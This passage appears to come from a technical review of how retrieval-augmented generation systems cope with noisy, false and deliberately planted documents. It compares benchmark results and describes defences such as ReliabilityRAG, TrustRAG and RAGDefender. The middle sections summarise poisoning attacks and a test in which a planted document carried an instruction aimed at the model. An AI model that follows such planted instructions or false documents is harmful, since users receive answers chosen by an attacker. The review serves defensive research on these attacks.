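Most of these models still scored far lower with false documents than they did from memory. Without documents, Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.6, but it fell to 29.9% when the documents contained a wrong answer, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Opus 4.6 scored only 3.9 points below its memory result in the same test, and 10.6 points above it when the documents asserted a wrong answer outright. A defence that made the model answer from memory would therefore have helped Qwen3 a great deal and Opus 4.6 very little. Opus's resistance may be partly an artefact, since a model from the same family wrote the false documents, but Sonnet 4 is also a Claude model and did much worse.

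Yang and colleagues conclude that filler text is comparatively harmless, but their filler, which was supposed to be uninformative, must often have included the answer, because Llama 3.1-8B scored 94.0 with it and 42.3 without documents. Magic Mushroom's multi-step questions have the same flaw. Yang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show how newer models cope when the search finds nothing useful.

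The mixed condition is closest to a neglected document collection. About 79% of the retrieved text came from damaged versions, yet three of the five models still did better with retrieval than from memory alone. Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse. But many of the damaged documents still contained the right answer, so the effective noise ratio was lower than 79%.

A test's design can also make noise appear to help. A 2024 study reported that adding random documents to the prompt could improve accuracy by up to about 35%. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) repeated the experiments and found that the benefit weakened or disappeared under other settings. One problem was that the original study used chat models without the dialogue format they were trained on. Adding random text to a prompt is therefore not a reliable way to improve answers.

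Performance can also fall gradually as noise increases. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that average F1 fell from 0.548 to 0.442, or by about a fifth, as the share of retrieved passages randomly replaced rose from 10% to 30%. Over the same range in Magic Mushroom, plain RAG with Llama-3.1-8B lost only 4.3 of its 81.1 points. The measures differ, but redundancy probably explains part of the gap. Losing two rewordings of the right passage makes little difference when seven remain in the prompt. With real search results, a random replacement may remove the only passage that contains the answer.

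### Newer tests of Self-RAG, CRAG and DRAGIN

In *AdaGATE*, Guo, Wang and Wang (2026) tested Self-RAG, which Magic Mushroom did not include, on 200 HotpotQA questions. They used GPT-4o mini without fine-tuning, so they tested Self-RAG's procedure without its trained reflection tokens. Self-RAG answered 60.5% of questions correctly and plain RAG 58.5%, a difference of four questions. Self-RAG's grader sometimes rejected every retrieved passage, leaving the model without any passages. CRAG avoids this by searching the web when it rejects everything.

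They then added reworded copies of the supporting passages to the collection. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 47.5% for plain RAG and from 60.5% to 49.0% for Self-RAG. A HotpotQA question needs two different passages, and the system retrieved only three, so several versions of one passage could crowd out the other. The copies are all true and relevant, so a filter that scores each passage on its own has no basis for removing them. Such copies helped plain RAG in Magic Mushroom's single-fact test, but they can reduce accuracy when a question needs several facts.

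*Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) compared a new method with CRAG and Self-RAG on six datasets. CRAG had the highest exact match on PopQA, at 45.5, unsurprisingly, since its evaluator was trained on examples from that dataset. On Musique, which has multi-step questions, CRAG was the best of the earlier methods but scored 18.2, against 22.7 for the new one. These datasets have no controlled noise ratio, so the scores do not show when CRAG's filter starts to help.

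Magic Mushroom adds noise only to the documents, so it cannot measure the effect of a badly worded question. Jang and colleagues ran DRAGIN with Llama 3.1-8B and a dense retriever on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its accuracy was 37.6% on the original questions, 23.0% on those with spelling errors and 17.9% on the volunteers' rewordings. Spelling errors also led the models to skip a needed search in up to 9.4% of cases.

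## When the documents are on topic but false

In Magic Mushroom, GPT-4 wrote the false documents. In ordinary use, they come from people who are mistaken, biased or lying, and some people add them to a collection on purpose. CRAG's evaluator mostly checks whether a document names the right person or thing, so it has no basis for rejecting these documents. Newer defences use other evidence, such as whether the documents agree with each other or with what the model learned in training.

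### Misleading text from Reddit

*Worse than Zero-shot?* introduces RAGuard, a benchmark for fact-checking political claims. Its documents come from Reddit discussions, so their errors are ones people really made. It sorts them into supporting, misleading and unrelated evidence.

When the search returned misleading documents, every RAG system in the test did worse than the same model without documents. CRAG scored 13 points lower than its model did alone. A post about a politician's claim usually names the politician whether or not the post is right, so an evaluator that matches names would probably let it through. The losses may be smaller on subjects that are less disputed than politics, such as who sang a song.

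A reader with the same posts would look at who wrote them. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge et al., 2025) tests whether RAG systems can do this, using CONFACT, a dataset that pairs questions with conflicting information from sources of differing credibility. Leading RAG methods had particular trouble with these conflicts. Adding background information about the media outlets to the search and to the generator's input improved their results significantly. SKR, DRAGIN and Self-RAG use no information about sources, and CRAG uses it only to favour Wikipedia pages in web searches.

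### How often models follow one false document

In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when one of five retrieved documents states a wrong answer the researchers chose in advance. The table gives percentages for plain RAG. MS MARCO is a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

| Model and dataset | Right from memory | Right with normal search results | Right with one false document | Gave the false answer |
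|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 64 | 82 | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 76 | 76 | 56 | 39 |
| GPT-4o, MS MARCO | 80 | 81 | 67 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 38 | 71 | 27 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 70 | 71 | 26 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MS MARCO | 75 | 79 | 28 | 70 |

Given one false document, GPT-4o scored 12 to 20 points lower than it did from memory alone, so on at least that share of questions it failed to give a correct answer that it could have produced without retrieval. Llama's score fell by 44 points on Natural Questions and 47 on MS MARCO. On these two datasets, normal search results raised either model's score by at most four points, much less than a false document lowered it.

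In the first Llama row, the rates of right and false answers add up to 108%, so some replies must have counted as both, probably because they named both answers. The last column may therefore overstate how often a model adopted the false document's answer.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) gave Llama-3-8B one false passage among five for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The false answer appeared in 60 replies. GPT-4o mini judged that 35 of these endorsed it and was unsure about nine. The rest of the 60 mentioned it without endorsing it. On Natural Questions, 42 replies endorsed the false answer.

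Warning the model that some of the evidence may be unreliable can backfire. When Dahal and Xiong added such an instruction, endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Their result comes from a small 2024 model, but it is a good reason to test a warning before relying on it.

Newer models differ widely in their resistance to false documents. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed close to its memory score in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but Qwen3-32B lost most of its accuracy, as GPT-5 did in *The Synthetic Web*. An operator cannot infer this resistance from a model's general ability or release date.

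### Documents planted on purpose

Anyone who can add or edit documents in a collection can plant false ones to make a system give a chosen answer. Researchers call this poisoning and measure it by the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the chosen answer.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against seven defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Defences that only try to detect planted text had a negligible effect on most attacks. A hybrid defence that combined detection with changes to the prompt or the system worked best, but gave only partial protection.

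Adding more text containing the correct answers to the collections also cut the success rate of one standard attack, from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA. Fewer of the planted documents reached the generator, and those that did appeared alongside more correct ones. Another attack still succeeded on about half of the questions in both expanded collections. This defence is available only for facts that many documents state.

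Attacks also succeeded much less often against systems that decide for each question whether to search. This is the same protection SKR had in Magic Mushroom.

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, tested Self-RAG with six planted passages for every genuine one, with and without their own filter, RAGDefender, in front of the generator.

| Dataset | Planted answers, Self-RAG alone | Planted answers, with RAGDefender | Accuracy, Self-RAG alone | Accuracy, with RAGDefender |
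|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73% | 5% | 7% | 45% |
| HotpotQA | 62% | 24% | 33% | 68% |
| MS MARCO | 57% | 10% | 31% | 68% |

Self-RAG gave the planted answer to an average of 64% of questions, as one would expect of a method that checks only whether an answer follows from its passage. Two other RAG systems in the same test did worse, averaging 74% and 90%. But Kim and colleagues used LLaMA-7B as the generator in all three systems. If this was the ordinary model, it lacked the training on reflection tokens that Self-RAG depends on, and the result would be weak evidence about the trained version.

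The nearest evidence on CRAG comes from Magic Mushroom's misinformation mixture, in which 40% of the documents were false. CRAG did about as well as plain RAG with Llama and nine points better with Qwen.

The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) groups defences by when they act: during the search, during reranking, during generation, or afterwards, when an operator traces a bad answer to the document that caused it. Many filters that act just before generation check for consistency. They rely on planted documents being easy to retrieve but inconsistent with the other evidence. ReliabilityRAG and TrustRAG are both filters of this kind, but they treat agreement between documents in nearly opposite ways.

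### Trusting the largest group that agrees: ReliabilityRAG

ReliabilityRAG, described by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, compares the documents with one another, which CRAG's evaluator cannot do. It works in four steps:

1. The generator answers the question from each document alone. The system drops any document that leads to the reply "I don't know".
2. A small model trained to detect contradictions compares every pair of answers.
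3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The generator answers the question from that set.

Suppose that the first and fourth of five ranked documents credit Sean Paul and the other three credit Rikrok. ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other, which is the three crediting Rikrok, so it answers Rikrok. If the fifth document did not name the singer, each side would have two documents, and ReliabilityRAG would answer Sean Paul because that pair includes the top-ranked document.

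The method therefore assumes that false documents are a minority and tend to rank low. Shen and colleagues had web search in mind, where search engines have spent more than two decades keeping manipulated pages away from the top. A company's internal search has no comparable protection.

In ReliabilityRAG's main experiments, one of ten documents contained an instruction aimed at the model instead of a false fact. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, plain RAG scored 66.6 without an attack, 31.2 with the planted document ranked first and 41.0 with it ranked tenth. ReliabilityRAG scored 66.0, 59.6 and 65.4 in the same conditions. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements. In a separate test with 50 relevant documents, a version of ReliabilityRAG that samples documents kept reasonable accuracy with up to 40% of them corrupted.

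Shen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of keeping a planted document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. At most a fifth of the documents may be corrupted, and the contradiction detector may make few mistakes. For two genuine documents, its rate of false alarms ε₁ must satisfy

$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \mu < \frac{1}{2}$$

where m is the number of genuine documents. With ten documents, two of them false, m is 8 and the rate must be below 6.25%. With 50 documents, ten of them false, it must be below 1.25%. The guarantee needs many documents, but the permitted error shrinks as their number grows. The detector that Shen and colleagues used is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests compare general sentences, not short answers, so the figures are only a rough guide,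 but they suggest that the guarantee may not apply in practice. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

Genuine documents can also seem to disagree. One true page might give the capacity of the Lewiston Maineiacs' arena as 4,000 and another as 3,677, the number of seats. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran their own implementation of the contradiction check on four document collections, and it removed 42.0% of the clean documents.

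The method selects false documents when they are the majority. Anyone who can plant one document can often plant several, and the method counts copies as if they were independent sources. The same problem affects RobustRAG, an earlier defence that also answers from each document separately and then combines the answers. In Dahal and Xiong's tests with five planted passages, replies using its keyword method endorsed the false answer on 71% of HotpotQA questions and 57% of Natural Questions.

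### Distrusting documents that are too alike: TrustRAG and RAGDefender

Documents written to support the same false answer often resemble each other. On MS MARCO, Kim and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between genuine ones, where 1 is the maximum. TrustRAG and RAGDefender use this difference to find the planted passages.

TrustRAG first embeds the retrieved documents and divides them into two groups by similarity. Before removing a suspiciously tight group, it checks how many words the group's documents share, so that it doesn't discard genuine documents grouped with a single false one. The generator then writes out relevant information from its training, compares this with the remaining documents, discards conflicting or unhelpful information, and decides whether its memory or the documents are more reliable.

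The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions items on which Llama-3.1-8B gave the planted answer. The last row instead shows the accuracy of the complete method.

| False documents among five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 73 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 50 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy, both stages | 82 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 83 |

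The first stage works when there are at least two false documents to group together. A single false document has no near-copy, and half of the answers still repeated its claim. Honest mistakes usually appear this way, as when one web page credits the wrong singer. Most of the protection then comes from the second stage, which relies on the model's memory.

A detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores can fail when all the retrieved passages are planted. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, one such detector caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA replies that contained the false answer when one passage was planted. When five planted passages filled the whole prompt, it caught none.

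RAGDefender estimates how many passages are planted and removes that number, starting with those most similar to the others. It needs no extra calls to a language model. For questions about a single fact, it splits the passages into two groups and treats one as planted. As described, it therefore always removes at least one passage, even from a clean set. Kim and colleagues report that this did little harm, since accuracy without an attack fell by 2% with Gemini and did not change with the other models. But they don't prove that planted passages always cluster, and the defence can fail when planted passages far outnumber genuine ones. With LLaMA-7B on HotpotQA, the attack success rate rose from 8% with equal numbers of each to 82% with 100 planted passages per genuine one.

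True documents can be near-copies too. Several newspapers may print the same agency report, and a company may keep five versions of one manual. A filter that treats similarity as evidence of planting would flag them. Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's first stage removed 24.4% of clean documents and RAGDefender 5.7%. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 did not report the share of clean documents removed at the recommended setting. A defence that removed every document would block all the planted ones, so the attack success rate means little without that share.

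### When memory cannot check the documents

TrustRAG's second stage most directly addresses the problem that CRAG and Self-RAG leave open, because it compares the documents with something outside them. When Zhou and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, one false document produced the planted answer on 4% to 8% of questions, compared with 24% to 48% for plain RAG. It took about twice as long as plain RAG.

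When all five retrieved documents were false, Llama-3.1-8B with TrustRAG answered 67% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 38% from memory. Genuine documents can't explain the 29-point gain, because none were retrieved. Writing down its knowledge first may help the model recall it, or the planted passages may contain true details around the false answer.

Dahal and Xiong's independent test supports the main result, but only when they count replies that endorse the false answer rather than all replies that contain it. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, 60 replies contained the false answer both before and after TrustRAG, which had removed it from 20 replies and added it to 20 others. A manual check of those 40 found that 16 of the removals were genuine, while only six of the additions endorsed the false answer. The other 14 additions mentioned it to question or reject it. GPT-4o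 mini's judgements also showed fewer endorsements with TrustRAG, down from 35 to 11 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 7 on Natural Questions. With five planted passages, TrustRAG's replies endorsed the false answer on about 10% of HotpotQA questions, against 71% for RobustRAG's method.

All of these questions are about public facts, which a model may know. *EcoSafeRAG* (2025), another proposed defence, objects that relying on memory defeats the purpose of RAG, which is to supply what the model does not know or has learned wrongly. It therefore compares itself only with TrustRAG's first stage. A new correction to an old fact and a planted falsehood both contradict the model's memory, and TrustRAG's second stage has no sure way to tell them apart.

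*CamoDocs* (2026) reports that TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the documents retrieved for NeoQA, a dataset about fictional events, although none were planted. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. Changing the similarity threshold did not solve the problem. This result is more relevant than the scores on Natural Questions to an operator whose documents contain private or recent information.

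### Searching for the document that decides: Socrates-RAG

A filter can only choose among the documents it receives. If they all repeat the same falsehood and the model has no knowledge of the subject, the filter cannot find the truth by counting how many documents support each answer or by checking them against the model's memory. Socrates-RAG (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) searches again. It lists the competing answers, picks a fact that would decide between them, and searches for a record of that fact. It can use the results to guide one more search. It then answers with citations, or abstains if the evidence is still inconclusive.

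Repeating the question about "It Wasn't Me" could return more pages that name Sean Paul. Searching for the single's credits might find a document that settles who sang on it.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 48 fictional cases about people, archives and stored objects. Each case began with several pages supporting the same false answer, while an official record elsewhere in the collection contained the true one. Because the facts were invented, the model could not already know them. The comparison system used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the same number of searches, but wrote ordinary search queries.

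| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 45 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary follow-up searches | 38 | 1 | 9 |
| TrustRAG | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| RobustRAG | 0 | 48 | 0 |

TrustRAG and RobustRAG could not have answered correctly, because the documents they received did not contain the correct answer and they could not search again. TrustRAG abstained in half of the cases, while RobustRAG gave the false answer every time.

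Most of the improvement came from searching again, since ordinary queries produced 38 correct answers. Choosing the query by the fact in dispute, as Socrates-RAG does, added seven more, all in the 24 cases that needed two searches in sequence. Socrates-RAG solved 21 of these, and ordinary queries solved 14. For example, the first search would find a record naming an archive, and the second would use that name to find where the object was stored. Both systems solved all 24 of the simpler cases. Socrates-RAG also wrote almost twice as much text, which raises its cost.

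The method assumes that a deciding document exists, that the search can reach it within two queries, and that the system can recognise it. The test was designed to meet the first two conditions. For the third, Zhao and colleagues added a rule that releases an answer only if it cites a final official record that directly gives the answer, or an intermediate record and the final record it leads to. The ordinary follow-up searches used the same rule, which may explain why they produced only one wrong answer. The rule checks only the text of the pages, so it is safe only if every page that looks like an official record is one. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that on the open web, a system would also need to check where each page came from.

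## Choosing a method and setting its thresholds

Every trigger and filter described so far prevents some wrong answers and loses some right ones. An operator can estimate both effects in four steps before adding one to a system:

1. Measure the no-retrieval baseline and plain RAG on the same questions.
2. Label a sample of retrieved sets as good or bad. A set is all the documents retrieved for one question.
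3. Measure how often the trigger or filter passes good sets and how often it passes bad ones.
4. Compare the points it would gain with the points it would lose.

### Measuring the two baselines

The first step needs a few hundred questions like those users ask, with checked answers. The generator answers each question once from memory and once with plain RAG. The operator should also count how many answers the documents corrected and how many they made wrong, because the two can cancel out in the average.

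Retrieval often adds little when a strong model answers questions on well-known subjects. In *RAG in the Wild*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) let seven models search a 1.4-trillion-token collection that included web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers. The table gives accuracy for three of the models on two groups of MMLU exam questions.

| Model | Science and technology, from memory | With documents | Social sciences, from memory | With documents |
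|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.8 | 47.7 | 54.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 80.3 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.3 | 77.5 | 90.0 | 89.1 |

A reranker barely changed these results. Xu and colleagues found one exception, SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which the larger models still gained from retrieval.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports results on 250 questions about fusion research. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 without documents and 63.9 or 64.5 with them, depending on the search system. The weaker Gemma 4 scored 34.7 without documents and 48.5 or 49.4 with them.

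Retrieval matters far more when the model cannot answer from memory. In *CORTEX* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 47.2% from memory and 96.1% with the right documents on questions that connect two documents. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two models scored close to the minimum on questions about a fictional world when given no documents, and the larger model did no better than the smaller. Questions about a company's internal documents are probably closer to these cases than to MMLU.

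Some generators are too weak to benefit from filtering. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that in models of up to 3 billion parameters, the right documents made about as many already correct answers wrong as noisy documents did. A filter cannot prevent that harm, because the documents it should let through also cause it. Operators using such a model would do better to change the generator.

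### Labelling retrieved sets

For the second step, someone reads the retrieved documents alongside the correct answer. A set is good if at least one document supports the answer, and bad otherwise. For a multi-step question, a good set must contain every fact the answer needs.

The operator then runs the filter on the same sets and records s, the share of good sets it passes, and f, the share of bad sets it passes. A trigger decides before any search, so the test should search for every question and count a set as passed if the trigger would have searched.

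The labels also let you compute plain RAG's accuracy separately on good and bad sets, which the next step requires.

### The break-even rule

Let q be the share of sets that are bad, and let A_g, A_b and A_0 be the accuracy with good documents, with bad documents and from memory. Plain RAG scores

$$(1-q)A_g + qA_b$$

If the model answers from memory whenever the filter rejects a set, the filtered system scores

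$$(1-q)\left[sA_g + (1-s)A_0\right] + q\left[fA_b + (1-f)A_0\right]$$

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the filter helps when

$$q(1-f)(A_0-A_b) > (1-q)(1-s)(A_g-A_0)$$

The left side is the gain from rejecting bad sets, and the right side is the loss from rejecting good ones.

On the Magic Mushroom noise benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1 with good document sets (A_g), 18.0 with bad ones (A_b) and 36.8 with no documents (A_0). Rejecting a good set therefore loses 47.3 points, and rejecting a bad one gains 18.8. Suppose a filter passes 90% of good sets and 50% of bad ones, and a fraction q of all sets are bad. The filter gains q × 0.5 × 18.8 = 9.4q points and loses (1 − q) × 0.1 × 47.3 = 4.73(1 − q), so it raises the average score once q exceeds 4.73 / 14.13, or about 33%.

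This filter raises the score from 51.1 to 53.4 when half of the sets are bad, but lowers it from 70.9 to 69.0 when a fifth are bad.

A trigger that ignores the documents passes good and bad sets equally often, so s = f. The pass rates cancel out, and the trigger beats plain RAG only if q exceeds 47.3 / 66.1, or about 72%. But above 72%, the model does even better if it never searches. Such a trigger is therefore never the best choice unless it can identify which questions the model can already answer.

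A filter with s = 0.9 and f = 0.5 also has an upper limit on the share of bad sets it can handle. Once about 82% of sets are bad, so many get through that the generator does better from memory alone. The limits depend on the generator, as these figures from the same benchmark show.

| Generator | Cost of rejecting a good set | Gain from rejecting a bad set | Filter is best when q is between | Break-even for a blind trigger |
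|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56.4 | 8.9 | 56% and 92% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 18.8 | 33% and 82% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.1 | 25.9 | 17% and 65% | 51% |

The filter starts to help sooner with the 70-billion-parameter model, because that model can answer more questions without retrieved documents, so wrongly rejecting a set of them does less harm.

The same reasoning applies to published scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG scored 13.2 points below plain RAG on clean documents and 3.7 points above it on pure noise. If every retrieved set were either clean or pure noise, CRAG would beat plain RAG only when more than 78% of sets were noise (13.2 / 16.9). But answering from the model's memory would beat CRAG when more than 69% were noise. With the thresholds used in that test, CRAG would therefore not be the best of the three options for any such mixture.

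### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses one value of A_0 for all questions, but a good trigger skips the questions that the model already knows. Suppose the model would answer 80% of the skipped questions correctly from memory, with A_g still at 84.1 and A_b at 18.0. Skipping a good set would then lower accuracy by only 4.1 points instead of 47.3, and the trigger would improve accuracy overall once about 6% of sets were bad. This example overstates the benefit, because a model that knows the answer is also less easily misled by bad documents. In practice, triggers are much worse at identifying the questions that the model knows. In the comparison of 35 adaptive methods, the best simple measure gained 1.6 points over plain RAG on Natural Questions, out of a possible 11.2.

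An operator can avoid this problem by measuring all three accuracies on only those questions whose sets the method rejects.

Real sets also mix good and bad documents. In Magic Mushroom, even when nine out of ten documents were noise, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with them than from memory alone. Rejecting such a set would lower the score, so a set counts as good if it contains at least one supporting document. A filter that removes individual documents can also improve a mixed set, but the rule doesn't measure this benefit.

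Small samples make the result uncertain. If an operator measures s = 0.9 on 100 good sets and f = 0.5 on 50 bad ones, the 95% ranges are roughly 0.84 to 0.96 and 0.36 to 0.64. Depending on where the true values fall in those ranges, the break-even point could be anywhere from 14% to 53%. With four times as many sets, it would be between about 24% and 43%. The rule is therefore best used to rule out methods that have no chance of helping. Before adopting a method that passes, the operator should run the complete system on new questions and count the answers it corrects and spoils.

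### Setting the threshold

Each threshold gives a filter a different pair of pass rates. The table shows the change in points compared with plain RAG for three invented pairs, using Llama-3.1-8B's scores.

| Threshold | s | f | 20% bad sets | 50% bad sets | 70% bad sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.50 | −1.9 | +2.3 | +5.2 |
| Strict | 0.70 | 0.20 | −8.3 | +0.4 | +6.3 |

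The best threshold becomes stricter as bad sets of retrieved documents become more common. An operator who copies a threshold from a paper is therefore assuming that their own search fails about as often as the paper's did.

If a filter outputs a reliable probability that a set is bad, the choice is simpler. With this generator, rejecting a bad set gains 18.8 points and rejecting a good one loses 47.3, so the filter should reject a set only when that probability exceeds 72%. This is the same calculation as for the blind trigger, applied to one set.

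Most scores are not reliable probabilities. Calibration adjusts them so that, for example, about 70% of the sets scored 0.7 are bad. It does not make the filter better at separating good sets from bad ones. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) tested calibration on systems that search until they are confident enough to answer. At the same threshold, calibration made their answers more accurate, but it also changed which questions they answered and how often they searched. The trade-off between accuracy and the amount of searching did not always improve. The calibration had been fitted to the models' confidence before any search, and after three searches the calibrated scores were less accurate than the raw ones for all three models.

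Thresholds also stop working when the model changes. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) found this problem in a different decision, when an assistant should offer a hint. Across six models, the threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied by more than a factor of three, and one model lost 28.0 F1 points with another model's threshold. An operator should therefore set the threshold again after replacing the generator, the evaluator, the retriever or the document collection.

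### What to do with a rejected set

The rule so far assumes that the model answers from memory after a rejection. With any other fallback, that fallback's accuracy replaces A_0. If a web search led to right answers on half of the rejected questions, rejecting a good set would lose 34.1 points and rejecting a bad one would gain 32.0. The filter with s = 0.9 and f = 0.5 would then improve accuracy once 18% of sets were bad, instead of 33%.

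Rejected questions are often harder than average, so the operator needs to measure the fallback on those questions. In Yalavarthi's reproduction of CRAG, the model's memory was a good fallback for questions about countries but useless for questions about authors. A system can therefore use different fallbacks for different kinds of question.

Memory is the wrong fallback for questions about private documents. If the model has no information about the subject, A_0 is close to zero, and rejecting a bad set of retrieved documents to answer from memory gains almost nothing. The remaining choices are to search again or abstain.

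Pu (2026), in *BELIEFRAG*, warns that deleting weak documents without replacing them can make a question harder to answer, so BeliefRAG removes unhelpful passages, rewords the query and searches again. By default, it answers when the estimated chance of a correct answer is at least 50%. Otherwise, it searches again only if another search has at least a 10% chance of making the question answerable. Across six datasets, it averaged an F1 of 0.572, against 0.555 for a system that always searched several times, and used 39% fewer tokens. The accuracy gain is small for a test with only 100 questions per dataset, so the reduction in tokens is the stronger result. Pu attributes most of the benefit to the new searches rather than to removing passages.

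Accuracy alone cannot show the value of abstaining, because it counts a wrong answer and an abstention as equally bad. The table instead scores Llama-3.1-8B's results with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. Everything that was neither right nor an abstention counts as wrong, which is slightly harsh on partly correct answers.

| Situation | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Net score |
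|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good documents | 84.1 | 2.4 | 13.5 | 70.6 |
| Bad documents | 18.0 | 5.9 | 76.1 | −58.1 |
| From memory | 36.8 | 14.8 | 48.4 | −11.6 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With this scoring, the model should abstain after a rejection rather than answer from memory. If the system abstained, the same filter would improve the score when more than about 20% of retrieved sets were bad. If it answered from memory, the threshold would be 26%. If a wrong answer loses c times as many points as a right one earns, the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). When c is 4, that chance must exceed 80%.

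### Access to the model and running cost

Some methods need information that an operator cannot get from a model behind an API.

| Method | What it needs from the generator | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SKR, nearest neighbours | Only its answers | Labelled questions |
| DRAGIN | Attention weights and token probabilities | A threshold for each model |
| SeaKR | Internal states | Many model calls |
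| CRAG | Nothing | A suitable evaluator and a web search |
| Self-RAG | Fine-tuning on reflection tokens | Training data |
| Chain-of-Note | Good obedience to a prompt, or fine-tuning | Time to write the notes |

Where attention weights are unavailable, token probabilities may be enough for a simple retrieval trigger. *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) describes TARG, in which the model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer without documents. One version measures the gap between the model's raw scores for its top two choices of each token. This gap is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so an API that returns those two probabilities is enough. TARG converts each gap g to exp(−g/3), averages the results, and searches if the average exceeds a threshold. Two equally likely tokens give 1, and probabilities of 90% and 5% give about 0.38.

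TARG also offers a simple way to control cost. To search for 20% of questions, the operator computes the score for a sample of questions and sets the threshold at the value that 20% of them exceed. If π is the share of questions searched, the expected number of tokens per question is

$$T_{\text{draft}} + (1-\pi)T_{0} + \pi\,(T_{\text{docs}} + T_{1})$$

where T_draft is the length of the draft, T_docs the length of the documents, and T_0 and T_1 the lengths of the answers without and with documents. With a draft of 20 tokens, answers of 50, documents of 1,250 and π = 0.2, the total is 20 + 40 + 260 = 320 tokens, compared with 1,300 for plain RAG. For a filter, the operator would have to add the cost of scoring the documents, and for CRAG the cost of its web searches. The saving comes only from skipped searches, so a filter that examines every set usually costs more than plain RAG.

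Checking uncertainty repeatedly can undo the time saved by searching selectively. When Wang, Wei and Ling had TARG recheck the model's uncertainty at intervals while it wrote, the share of questions searched rose from 6.2% to 88.2% at one threshold, and the time per question rose from 4.1 to 20.6 seconds. Exact match hardly changed (39.0 and 38.8). Each check is another chance to cross the threshold, so a threshold chosen for one check is too low for many.

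The accuracy gains reported for TARG are less convincing. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, TARG scored 83.8, against 80.8 for never searching, but it searched for only 0.1% of questions. Those searches could have added at most 0.1 points, so the rest of the 3-point gain must come from something else, perhaps a difference in how the system generated its answers. Plain RAG scored only 67.6, which suggests the search itself needed improving first.

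An analysis of TARG's errors on the same dataset also shows that uncertainty is a poor guide to whether documents will help. Among the questions above the threshold, documents spoiled answers to 15.2% of all questions in the sample and corrected only 2.6%. (These shares do not fit a search rate of 0.1%, although the paper reports using the same threshold for both.)

### Choosing between methods for each question

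An operator with several retrieval methods could use a router, a model that picks one for each question. *RAGRouter-Bench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,727 questions about Wikipedia articles, literature, legal documents and medical textbooks. The routers chose among answering from memory, ordinary dense search, search over a graph of linked names and facts, a hybrid of the two searches, and repeated searching. The routers could also predict that no method would answer correctly.

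With DeepSeek-V3 as the generator, the best router reached 43.7% correct answers, compared with 39.3% for always using one fixed method, 39.1% for choosing at random and 60.8% for a perfect choice. The gain over the fixed method is weak evidence for routing, because that method was the one most often best, not the one with the highest average score. Its scores match those of ordinary dense search. The hybrid did better than the router on three of the four collections.

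| Collection | Dense search | Hybrid | Best overall router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 26.4 | 38.6 | 35.6 |
| Literature | 48.8 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Legal | 32.2 | 36.1 | 33.8 |
| Medical | 61.1 | 64.7 | 61.7 |

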